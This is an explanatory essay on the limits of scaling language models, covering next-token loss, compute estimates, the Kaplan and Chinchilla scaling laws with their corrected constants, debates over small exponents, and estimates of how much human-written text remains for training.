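# Data, compute and error as limits on scaling language models

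## Next-token prediction, its loss, and the two arguments for a limit

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the start of a sentence, it computes how likely each possible continuation is, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT produces its answers by repeatedly sampling from those probabilities. Much of the progress since 2020 has come from larger models, more training text and more computing power. Sceptics argue that this should stop working because text, chips and money are finite, and because a system that runs on probabilities will sometimes make mistakes. Both arguments depend on how these models learn and on the loss, a measure of prediction error.

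### From text to probabilities

A model reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, each usually a word or part of one. The model described in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) has a vocabulary of 200,019 tokens. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) counted four to five characters per token in the models and texts they examined.

The model turns the tokens so far into long lists of numbers and passes these through many layers of arithmetic. At the end stands one score for every token in the vocabulary. A last step exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so that the results are all positive and add up to 1. These are the probabilities. To write, the program draws one token according to them, appends it to the text and runs the whole calculation again. Such a model is autoregressive: each new token depends on all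 the earlier ones, including those the model itself produced. The probability of a passage is then a product,

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁),

where the bar means "given".

The adjustable numbers inside the layers are the model's parameters. They start out random, so the first predictions are useless. The training program runs the model on real text and compares its predictions with the tokens that actually come next. For every parameter, it uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change would make the correct token more probable. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly in those directions and moves on to the next batch of text. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, raising the probability of the correct token lowers the combined probability of the other 200,018.

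### The loss, worked through

The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Treat each word as one token, and suppose a model gives them these (made-up) probabilities:

| Token | Probability given the preceding text | Negative natural logarithm |
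|---|---|---|
| I | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| really | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| like | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| chocolate | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The last column adds up to 10.60, and dividing by four gives a loss of 2.65. If training doubled the probability of "chocolate" to 0.20, the loss on this sentence would fall by 0.17.

Because of the logarithm, the loss is large when the model is confidently wrong. A token that the model gave a probability of 1 has a loss of 0, one it gave 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one it gave 0.0001 has a loss of 9.2.

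Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, here about 14.1. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had faced 14 equally likely tokens at each position. The natural logarithm of the perplexity is the loss, 2.65, so log-perplexity and loss are the same quantity. OpenAI reports log-perplexity in its 2026 post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, while Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) report cross-entropy loss in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, using nats, the unit that natural logarithms give.

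A model that spread its probability evenly over Microsoft AI's vocabulary would have a loss of 12.2. OpenAI's newest models have reached losses below 0.8 on the company's own code, which means they assigned a typical (geometric mean) probability of about 0.45 or more to the token that came next.

Loss figures are comparable only when the models use the same tokenizer and are tested on the same text, because different vocabularies split text into different pieces and some texts are more predictable than others. For this reason, Microsoft AI used identical tokenizers for all its candidate models. It scored them on text that it had kept out of training.

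When researchers measure the loss, the model is always given the real preceding text, even if its own last prediction was badly off. Microsoft AI counts this as an advantage because it limits how far a minor error can compound. A chatbot in use continues from its own output, including any mistakes, so the loss doesn't directly measure what happens after an error.

### Why the loss cannot reach zero

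Suppose that writers follow the words "she poured a cup of" with "tea" 80% of the time and "coffee" 20% of the time, and that nothing earlier in the text shows which it will be. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 0.50 at this point, which is the lowest possible. A model that gives each word 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives "tea" 99% and "coffee" 1% has a loss of 0.93.

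That floor is the irreducible loss. The general statement is

loss = entropy of the text + divergence between text and model.

The entropy is the average unpredictability of the text itself (the 0.50), and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the extra loss from having the probabilities wrong (0.19 for the even split). In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) called the entropy the irreducible loss and the divergence the reducible loss. Training can lower only the reducible loss. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) states that the entropy is strictly a property of the data, and that the divergence vanishes only when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

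Nobody knows how high the floor is for real text. Henighan and colleagues estimated one for images of 8 by 8 pixels, where billion-parameter models came close to it, but they had no meaningful estimate for language. Decades earlier, Claude Shannon had asked people to guess the next character of a text, and he took his results to mean that extra context stopped helping after about 100 characters. Scheibner and colleagues ran the same test with four language models. On ordinary web text, the models' predictions kept improving out to about 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of levelling off, though for poetry the curve seemed to flatten. A model's loss is an upper bound on the entropy, so these results lower the highest value the floor could have but don't determine where it is.

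The irreducible loss includes uncertainty about which of several correct wordings comes next, so it is not a rate of unavoidable mistakes. For example, a programmer may call a variable "total" or "sum", and a model that cannot predict which name was chosen incurs loss even though either program runs. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) makes this point formally. Many token sequences can satisfy one specification, so the exact wording of correct code stays uncertain even where the problem statement settles what the code must do. A model can therefore assign a typical probability of 0.45 per token and still write code that works nearly every time.

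### Parameters, tokens and compute

Three quantities describe the size of a training run: the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, and the compute C, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). D counts every token the model processes, so text it processes twice counts twice.

Kaplan and colleagues tied the three together with a simple count. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, another four. Hence

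C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The count leaves out the operations a model uses to compare tokens across its context. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, these typically made up less than 10% of the total for models at the time.

Microsoft AI's model makes a good recent example, with one complication. It has 962 billion parameters but sends each token through only some of them, a design known as mixture of experts, and only the 34.7 billion that are active for a given token enter the formula. The main pretraining run covered 30 trillion tokens:

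6 × (34.7 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

For GPT-3, with 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the same calculation gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The 2026 model therefore used about twenty times the compute with a fifth as many active parameters, because it was trained on a hundred times as much text. Parameter count alone can be a very misleading guide to compute. *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, at 36 trillion tokens and 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is over five times GPT-3's compute for a model less than a twentieth of its size.

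### Pretraining, post-training and use

Everything so far concerns pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Pretraining produces a base model. According to Microsoft AI, this model has broad knowledge and is competent at prediction, but pretraining doesn't determine how it should behave or how much computation it should use on a hard question. A base model given a question may well continue with three more, because the web contains lists of questions.

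Post-training makes this raw predictor useful. It may include further next-token training on good examples. The other large part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more probable. The 6ND formula undercounts the compute for reinforcement learning, because the model must also generate the text it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 8 operations per parameter for each token of the sampled responses, or 10 if a reference copy of the model also scores them.

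When the model is used after training, its parameters no longer change, and each token takes only a forward calculation of two operations per active parameter, or about 69 billion operations for Microsoft AI's model. The amount of calculation behind an answer therefore depends on how many tokens the model writes. A chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, adds calculation in this way. Because the model reads its own text back, it can use a partial result from line three when writing line four. Microsoft AI's model learned to produce such chains during reinforcement learning, without first seeing examples of reasoning traces.

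None of this shows up in the loss, which measures how well a model predicts each token of a given text, not what the model can work out when it can write out its reasoning. OpenAI lists this as a weakness of the measure, noting that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increases capabilities without reducing perplexity.

### The resource argument and the error argument

The resource argument starts from the fact that each further drop in loss of a given size takes a larger increase in data and compute than the one before. In the fits of Kaplan and colleagues, doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by only about 5%. People have written a limited amount of text, chip production and power supply can grow only so fast, investors will spend only so much, and a training run has to finish while its result is still useful. Even unlimited spending could not bring the loss below a floor,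 called the irreducible loss. The argument concludes that progress will level off as returns shrink and costs rise steeply. Its weakest step is the assumption that ability levels off when loss does. Henighan and colleagues found that image models kept getting better at classifying pictures, after some extra training for it, even where their predictive loss had begun to flatten near its floor. OpenAI expects something similar for language, with smaller gains in loss bringing larger leaps in intelligence. This expectation deserves some caution because it comes from a developer that has not located the floor for language, but a flattening loss curve would not by itself show that ability had stopped improving.

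The error argument would apply even with unlimited data and compute. A model's last step gives every token a probability above zero, so random sampling always has some chance of picking a wrong one. A long proof may need hundreds of correct steps. If each step has the same chance of error e, the chance of getting all n steps right is (1 − e)^n, which shrinks as n grows, so the argument concludes that sufficiently long reasoning must fail. Majumdar derives a more careful version, in which token-by-token generation reduces reliability at a rate that depends on how strongly the parts of the output are connected. The simple version assumes that the risk per step stays large enough to matter and that nothing later in the process catches the mistake. It also assumes that unlikely tokens are wrong, which is often false, as the variable names showed.

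Either argument could hold without the other. If the supply of text and power stopped growing, models might stop improving, but the reliability they had already reached might be enough for very long proofs. Models with unlimited supplies but some remaining rate of uncorrected error would keep becoming more knowledgeable and fluent, yet they would still fail at a long enough derivation. Majumdar's paper makes the same distinction, with one barrier for the reliability that a task permits and another for how fast data and parameters close the gap to it. The paper puts the ceiling on reliability at 1 for formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified code, because the problem itself determines what counts as correct. Any limit in this domain, where the error argument is supposed to be strongest, therefore has to come from the process of generation rather than the task.

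## Why each further drop in loss costs more

The resource argument depends on how much more data and compute a given drop in loss requires. Researchers estimate this by training many small models, recording each one's final loss, and fitting a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. A developer can then use the law to forecast the loss of a large run from small ones. Two such laws have shaped the field. Depending on which law a critic starts from and which part of the loss they mean, halving it takes about fifty times the compute, takes a million times the compute, or is impossible with any amount of data and compute.

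### The laws of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. When only one resource was scarce, the loss followed a power law in that resource:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 for limited parameters,

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 for limited data,

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 for limited compute, divided in the best way between model size and data.

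Here C is in petaflop-days, the work of a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. In a power law, every tenfold increase in the resource reduces the loss by the same percentage. For compute, the reduction is 11%, whether from one petaflop-day to ten or from a thousand to ten thousand.

By these fits, the best use of extra compute was a larger model. Parameters should grow as C^0.73 and tokens only as C^0.27, so ten times the compute would call for a model about five times as large and roughly twice the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this looks odd at first, since the loss responds more strongly to data (0.095) than to parameters (0.076). Kaplan and colleagues derived the split from a different fit, which expressed the loss as a function of model size and the number of training steps. The part that depended on steps shrank with an exponent of 0.76, ten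 times the exponent for size. A large model therefore soon had little left to gain from more training, and the most efficient point to stop was about 10% above the loss it would eventually have reached. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher both fitted this pattern. Gopher had 280 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens.

None of the three formulas has a floor, so taken literally they would let the loss fall to zero. The researchers who proposed them knew this was wrong. They also found that their fits conflicted, because at large enough scale the compute law predicted a lower loss than was possible under the data law. The two curves crossed at around 10⁴ petaflop-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7, though these figures could be off by a factor of ten either way. The researchers concluded that the laws must break down at or before this point. Microsoft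 AI's 2026 pretraining run used about seven times the compute at which the curves crossed.

### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor into the formula. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters to represent all the patterns in the text (the size term), and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on too little text (the data term). These two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, respectively, and together they make up the reducible loss. The formula remains the usual baseline. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, start from it and add a penalty for repeated text,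 because the original assumes that every token is new.

The 2022 paper also changed the advice on model size. In its three estimates, the best number of parameters grows with compute C as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46, compared with C^0.73 in the earlier work. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow about equally fast.

Hoffmann and colleagues trace the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and much of the final improvement depends on the decline ending when the data does. The 2020 experiments used one fixed schedule for all models. Partway through such a run, a model's loss is higher than it would have been on a schedule of the right length, so short runs looked worse than they should have. Most of the 2020 models were also very small, many under 100 million parameters, and the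 best model size departs slightly from a power law as compute budgets grow. Researchers who later tried to reconcile the results also point to the earlier practice of leaving the parameters that encode the vocabulary out of the count. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reviews these attempts and finds that the 2022 advice holds when the analysis behind it is perturbed in various ways.

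DeepMind tested the advice by training Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times as much text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%, though it did worse in four subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effects of model size and amount of text, because Chinchilla also had a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different tokenizer and data mix.

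Smaller models take less compute to run and less memory to store, so developers began training them on more than the compute-optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes models of 8 and 70 billion parameters that kept improving up to 15 trillion tokens, which is nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter for the smaller model. Training a small model for this long is an inefficient way to lower loss with a given amount of training compute, but it makes sense if the model will answer questions for millions of people.

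### The corrected constants

The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They were wrong, and the errors affect estimates of how much compute a further drop in loss requires. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered data for 240 of the training runs from a published figure, reading model size and compute from the position of each dot and loss from its colour. The original formula fitted these points badly. It also implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind's two other methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The published confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs.

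There were two causes. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 looks harmless, but D is so large that it inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. In addition, the fitting program had averaged errors where it should have summed them, and so it stopped before it had found the best fit. One of the lead authors of the 2022 paper confirmed this. The refit is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658,

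and it gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods.

Some of these numbers are still uncertain. The standard error is 0.03 on E and 0.02 on each exponent, and at 10²⁶ FLOP the refit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. The form of the formula could also still be revised. *Skaling* (2026) keeps Chinchilla's exponents but lets model size and data interact, as the joint formula of 2020 did. In tests on the farthest extrapolations, this cut the error from 9.8 to 1.6 on one selection of training runs, but only from 2.5 to 2.3 on a fuller selection.

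### What it costs to halve the reducible loss

With a fixed compute budget C = 6ND, a larger model leaves room for fewer tokens. At the best split, moving a little compute from one to the other neither raises nor lowers the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

The size term and the data term therefore stay in a fixed ratio along the compute-optimal curve, and to halve their sum a developer has to halve both. Halving the size term takes 2^(1/α) times the parameters, and halving the data term takes 2^(1/β) times the tokens. Compute is proportional to the product of the two, so it must grow by a factor of 2^(1/α + 1/β). The same relation, written for any change, is

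L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

The refit gives an exponent on compute of 0.178, so halving the reducible loss takes 7.3 times the parameters and 6.7 times the tokens, or about 49 times the compute. The original exponents give 91 times the compute as printed and 88 times before rounding. Besiroglu and colleagues left five outlying runs out of their main fit, and including them would lower the refit's figure to about 35. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes tens of times the compute, and the refit's 49 is the best single estimate.

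The formula gives the following for real and hypothetical models:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |
| 49 times Chinchilla's compute | 514 billion | 9.3 trillion | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.90 |
| Unlimited size and data | – | – | 0 | 0 | 1.82 |

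Gopher had more parameters than it needed, and more than two thirds of its reducible loss came from a shortage of training text.

The last column shows why it matters whether a critic wants to halve the reducible loss or the total loss. Only 0.16 of Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97 is reducible. Using 49 times the compute would halve that part but lower the total by just 4%. No amount of compute could halve the total, because 0.99 is far below the floor for this text.

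### The argument from small exponents

Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi work on scientific computer simulation, where researchers routinely ask how fast the error shrinks as they add resources. A standard example is the Monte Carlo method, which estimates a quantity from random samples. Its error varies inversely with the square root of the number of samples, an exponent of 0.5, so cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many samples. People in the field already consider this slow.

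Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, applied the same test to the exponents of 2020, rounding them up to 0.1, which they considered generous. Cutting the error tenfold then takes 10^(1/0.1), or ten billion, times the resources. With the compute exponent of 0.05, it takes 10²⁰ times. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, made the same point about halving the error, which takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the resources at an exponent of 0.1. At 0.05 it would take about a million times. They conclude that scaling of this kind is unsustainable, not that loss will stop falling. They define a wall as a point past which more resources make the error worse, and they accept that nobody has found one. They consider the debate about walls marginal because the slope is already so shallow that further improvement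 takes too many resources.

The arithmetic is correct, but critics have questioned whether the loss is an error in the relevant sense. The 2025 paper partly agrees with them. It calls the loss a "pseudo-metric", acknowledges that a slightly wrong prediction of the next word often doesn't matter, and says that the loss is an even weaker guide to models that reason at length. The 2026 paper accepts less of the criticism. It argues that a sound numerical method must converge on the right answer as resources grow, a requirement called consistency, and that a discipline that waives this requirement gives up something basic.

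Even a perfect model of text has some loss, called the irreducible loss. A model that reached zero loss on a sample of sentences about cups of tea and coffee would have memorised the sample and got the probabilities wrong. The counterpart of a numerical error is the reducible loss, which is the loss above that minimum. Under the Chinchilla law, the reducible loss goes to zero as model size and data grow, so it meets the consistency requirement.

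The other objection concerns the floor, which Succi and colleagues call the pedestal. Fitting a pure power law to a curve that levels off above zero makes the exponent come out too small. With unlimited data, the refit gives a loss of 2.61 for a model of 100 million parameters and 2.17 for one of a billion. A pure power law through these two points has an exponent of 0.08, although the size term in the refit falls with an exponent of 0.35. The 2020 exponent was 0.076. The two studies used different text and counted parameters differently, so the match is partly luck, but exponents this small are about what one would expect if the Chinchilla law were true and the fit left out the floor.

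Succi and colleagues reply that the floor makes matters worse. They define a running exponent, the percentage by which the loss falls when a resource grows by 1%. For a curve with a floor it works out as

running exponent = α × (reducible loss / total loss).

As a model grows, the reducible share of its loss shrinks, and the running exponent falls from Chinchilla's one third towards the range of 0.05 to 0.1 and then lower. They infer that the larger exponent is irrelevant to the large models in use. They are right that irreducible loss dominates, since it makes up 92% of Chinchilla's predicted loss. If anything, they understate the effect, because Chinchilla's exponent on compute is about 0.014 by their measure.

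The problem with the running exponent is that it measures the rate of decline of the total loss, so it goes to zero as any model approaches the floor, however fast the model gets there. It would be zero both for a model that had learned everything learnable and for one that had stopped learning. Kaplan and colleagues had already described a way to see this problem. Adding a random string of tokens to every test passage raises the loss by a constant, because nobody can predict random tokens, but the model is as good as before. If the noise doubled the floor, Chinchilla's running exponent would roughly halve. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that distance from the floor would be a more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in it might improve quality significantly.

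Under the refit, Chinchilla's total loss is only about 1% lower than Gopher's, but its reducible loss is 14% lower. Chinchilla also scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU. The two models differed in other ways too, so this comparison can't establish how much ability improves with a given drop in loss. It does show that a small change in total loss is a poor guide to how much a model has improved.

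The 1,024-fold and 10²⁰-fold figures therefore don't measure the compute needed for better prediction, but a milder version of the argument holds. If training methods stay fixed, each halving of the reducible loss multiplies the required compute by 49, so cutting the loss to a quarter takes about 2,400 times the compute, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 400,000 times. From Chinchilla's starting point, a tenfold cut would take about 2.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, nearly 40,000 times the compute of Microsoft AI's run. Better training methods reduce the compute needed. Anyone relying on pretraining alone to reduce the error tenfold would have good reason to worry about the compute required, but it is much less clear that useful progress requires so large a reduction.

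### Diminishing returns are the forecast

In November 2024, after Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's next model was falling short of expectations, the economist Scott Sumner argued on Econlib that language models faced severe diminishing returns to data. He wrote that someone who had absorbed ten good economics textbooks would not know even twice as much after a hundred more. The independent writer Gwern Branwen agreed in the comments but said this should not have been news to anyone in the field: "The returns have always diminished, right from the start." Developers had measured the decline and used it to plan their models.

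The refit predicts smaller gains from each tenfold increase in compute even when scaling goes as expected. Starting from Chinchilla, three successive increases lower the predicted loss by 0.053, 0.035 and 0.023. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and lowers the loss by about a third less. On ordinary axes the curve flattens, and it would have looked just as flat if plotted in 2020. A plateau would show up as measured losses above the curve predicted from earlier, smaller runs.

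Branwen thought the rumours of 2024 mattered only because they hinted at such a shortfall, and he listed several things they might mean. A training run could have failed for technical reasons. It could have gone smoothly but produced a model that predicted text less well than forecast. The new model might have had only ten times GPT-4's compute, in which case a modest gain was to be expected, because earlier generations had increased compute a hundredfold or more. Or the loss could have fallen on schedule without improving test scores or users' opinion of the model. Only a loss above the forecast would count against the scaling law itself. If a model predicted text as well as forecast but was no more useful, the link between loss and ability would have failed, and no law in this section covers that link.

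### Why a power law?

We can trust a fitted curve beyond the range of its data only as far as we can trust the explanation for its shape. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says it is unresolved why cross-entropy loss follows a power law. The three leading explanations have different implications for where the curve would end.

One explanation starts from the geometry of the data. Suppose that d independent coordinates are enough to locate any text. A model with N parameters can be pictured as dividing this d-dimensional space into N small cells and fitting a simple function in each. The cells have sides of length N^(−1/d). If the model fits a flat value in each cell, its error is proportional to the side, and the squared error falls as N^(−2/d). If it fits a slope, the squared error falls as N^(−4/d). Succi and colleagues take this theory from earlier work by Sharma and Kaplan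 and conclude that data with more than 40 dimensions must have an exponent below 0.1, which means that error falls slowly as the model grows. They put the dimension for language models at around 100. The exponent would be even smaller for rough, jagged data.

That conclusion doesn't follow. They introduce 4/d as a lower bound on the exponent, and a lower bound of 0.04 is compatible with an actual exponent of 0.35. The error in the derivation is also the distance between the model's function and the true one, which is zero for a perfect fit. It corresponds to the reducible loss, so the theory applies to Chinchilla's exponents, not to exponents fitted to the total loss, which includes the floor. In this theory, adding parameters keeps lowering the loss toward the floor because more parameters always allow finer cells. The dimension of the data determines how many more parameters each refinement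 takes.

Another account, the quantization model of Michaud, Liu, Girit and Tegmark, treats what a model learns as a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge. Some, such as closing a bracket, are useful in almost every sentence, and others in one document in a million. A model learns the most common ones first because they lower the loss most. If the kth most common skill has a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α), a model that has learned the first n skills still has loss from the rest, whose frequencies add up to an amount proportional to 1/n^α. If the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its number of parameters, this sum gives the size term.

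Under this theory, loss would keep falling until the model had learned every skill on the list, or until the remaining skills were too rare in the training text to learn. The theory also gives a reason to expect that changes in loss won't always match changes in usefulness. A step needed only in advanced proofs hardly ever occurs in web text, so learning it barely changes the average loss, though it may be very useful to a mathematician.

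The third account, from Liu, Liu and Gore, is about how models store what they know. A model represents each feature of the text (that it is in French, say, or that a quotation is open) as a direction in a space with as many dimensions as the model's width. There are many more features than dimensions, so the directions overlap (this is called superposition) and the features interfere with one another. For directions spread evenly through a space of m dimensions, the average squared overlap is 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference. The parameter count, N, grows with the number of layers times the square of the width. If developers deepen and widen their models in proportion, N grows as m³, and a loss caused by interference falls as N^(−1/3), which is close to the refit's exponent for size, 0.348.

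This is the only one of the three accounts that gives a number close to the measured exponent without first estimating some property of the text. It also gives the most definite point at which increasing model size would stop helping. Once a model was wide enough to give every feature its own direction, interference would disappear, and so would the size term. Only the data term would then remain above the floor, and it can be lowered only with more text or better use of it.

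## How much human text exists and how fast training uses it

How far the data term can shrink depends on how much text people have written, how much of it is worth training on, and how fast developers are using it up. The usual estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* (2022, heavily revised in 2024), by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Their central estimate of the stock of text is about 300 trillion tokens, and they expected a single training run to use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

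### Counting the web

Nobody has a full copy of the web, so Villalobos and colleagues started by estimating the size of Google's index. They looked up how many pages Google reported for each of 100 words, some common and some rare, and used a large sample of web text to estimate what share of pages contain each word. If one page in a thousand contains a word, and Google reports 250 million pages with it, the index holds about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was 250 billion, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Google's result counts are rough, since the interface they used gave about twice as many results as the ordinary search page for the same words.

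They took the length of an average page from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It comes to about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

All three inputs are uncertain, so the estimate comes from simulations that drew each one from a range. The median result was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl alone holds about 130 trillion.

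Another estimate starts from how much text internet users upload, which was an estimated 180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024. Scaling this by the number of users in each year and adding up the years gives 3,100 trillion tokens. That total includes pages that search engines cannot reach, so it is an upper bound on the indexed web. It is consistent with the estimate of 510 trillion tokens but doesn't confirm it.

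### From raw text to usable text

Much web text does not improve a model. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues drew on, ordinary filters cut a sample of Common Crawl to 20% of its size, and discarding half of what remained produced the best model. They judged that developers could train on between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss in performance.

They then adjusted upwards, because a model can learn more from a text by training on it several times. They estimated that repetition was equivalent to having three to five times as much text. The two adjustments roughly cancel, since four times 20% of 510 trillion is about 400 trillion tokens, close to the value in the paper's projection. In a summary for Epoch AI's website, also titled *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a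 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The figure of 300 trillion tokens already includes repeated passes over the same text. The distinct usable text is 10% to 40% of 510 trillion tokens, or roughly 50 to 200 trillion. Dataset sizes usually exclude repetition. Our World in Data (2026), which publishes Epoch AI's figures, counts each data point once however often the model sees it. Dividing 300 trillion by a dataset size counted this way makes the supply look several times larger than it is.

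### When a training run would need all of it

The stock of human text grows slowly. Google's index had stayed about the same size for a decade, perhaps because old pages disappear about as fast as new ones appear, and Villalobos and colleagues assumed growth of 0% to 10% a year. Training sets grew much faster, by a factor of 2.4 a year across about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. The largest training set in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, the largest would hold 24 trillion in 2025, 58 trillion in 2026, 138 trillion in 2027 and 332 trillion in 2028.

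Datasets cannot keep growing at that rate unless compute does too, so the team made a second projection from compute. With about 20 tokens per parameter, the compute-optimal ratio, a run on D tokens has D/20 parameters. Putting this into C = 6ND and solving for D gives

D = √(20C / 6).

They gave the two projections equal weight. Their median estimate for when a training run would use the whole stock was 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. The interval is narrow, even though the stock is uncertain by a factor of ten, because datasets grow 2.4 times a year. At that rate, a tenfold error in the estimated stock would move the date by less than three years.

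The formula can be applied to a budget of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the compute of the largest runs in 2024. The table gives the tokens needed at this budget and at 10, 100 and 1,000 times as much:

| Compute (FLOP) | Compute-optimal | Overtrained 5 times | Overtrained 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 13 trillion | 29 trillion | 130 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 41 trillion | 91 trillion | 410 trillion |
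| 5 × 10²⁷ | 130 trillion | 290 trillion | 1,300 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 410 trillion | 910 trillion | 4,100 trillion |

A compute-optimal run with 10 times the 2024 compute budget would use 14% of the 300 trillion tokens of human text. A run with 100 times that budget would use 43%, and one with about 540 times would use all of it.

The last two columns show what happens when developers train smaller models on more text. A model overtrained by a factor of five has five times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter. At the same compute, it has 1/√5 as many parameters and trains on √5 times as much text. The stock then runs out at about 108 times the 2024 compute budget. If the factor is 100, it runs out at little more than five times that budget.

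Developers often overtrain models, meaning they train a smaller model on more data than would make the best use of training compute, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues modelled a developer dividing a fixed amount of compute between training and serving customers. The most profitable degree of overtraining ranged from almost none to a factor of 100, depending on how strongly demand responded to price and quality. Overtraining by a factor of five brought the projected date at which training exhausts the stock of human text forward to 2027, and a factor of 100 brought it forward to 2025.

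### What developers have disclosed

Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Alibaba's Qwen3, released in 2025, used 36 trillion, more than the 24 trillion projected for that year. Microsoft AI's 2026 model used 30 trillion in its main pretraining run, about half of the 58 trillion projected.

Two of the largest developers are missing from this comparison. OpenAI published the number of training tokens for GPT-3 but not for GPT-4, and Google did not publish it for Gemini Ultra. Villalobos and colleagues guessed that GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were each trained on about 13 trillion tokens, assuming compute-optimal training. If OpenAI had overtrained GPT-4 by a factor of ten, the same compute would imply about 40 trillion. The projection was about the largest training runs, so the unpublished counts from these companies are the most likely to confirm or refute it.

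In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared open models with the compute-optimal line and found most of them overtrained, but warned that the token counts in developers' reports might include repeated text.

Overtraining explains much of the size of these datasets. Microsoft AI's run used 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for which the formula gives a compute-optimal dataset of only 4.5 trillion tokens, less than a sixth of what the company used. The formula is only a rough guide here, because it was fitted to models that use all their parameters on every token, and Microsoft AI's model does not. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 was trained on 15 times the compute-optimal number of tokens. A compute-optimal run on 36 trillion tokens would use about 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over 60 times the compute of Microsoft AI's run. Developers who ran short of text could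 therefore keep scaling for some time by training larger models on the text they already had, though those models would cost more to run.

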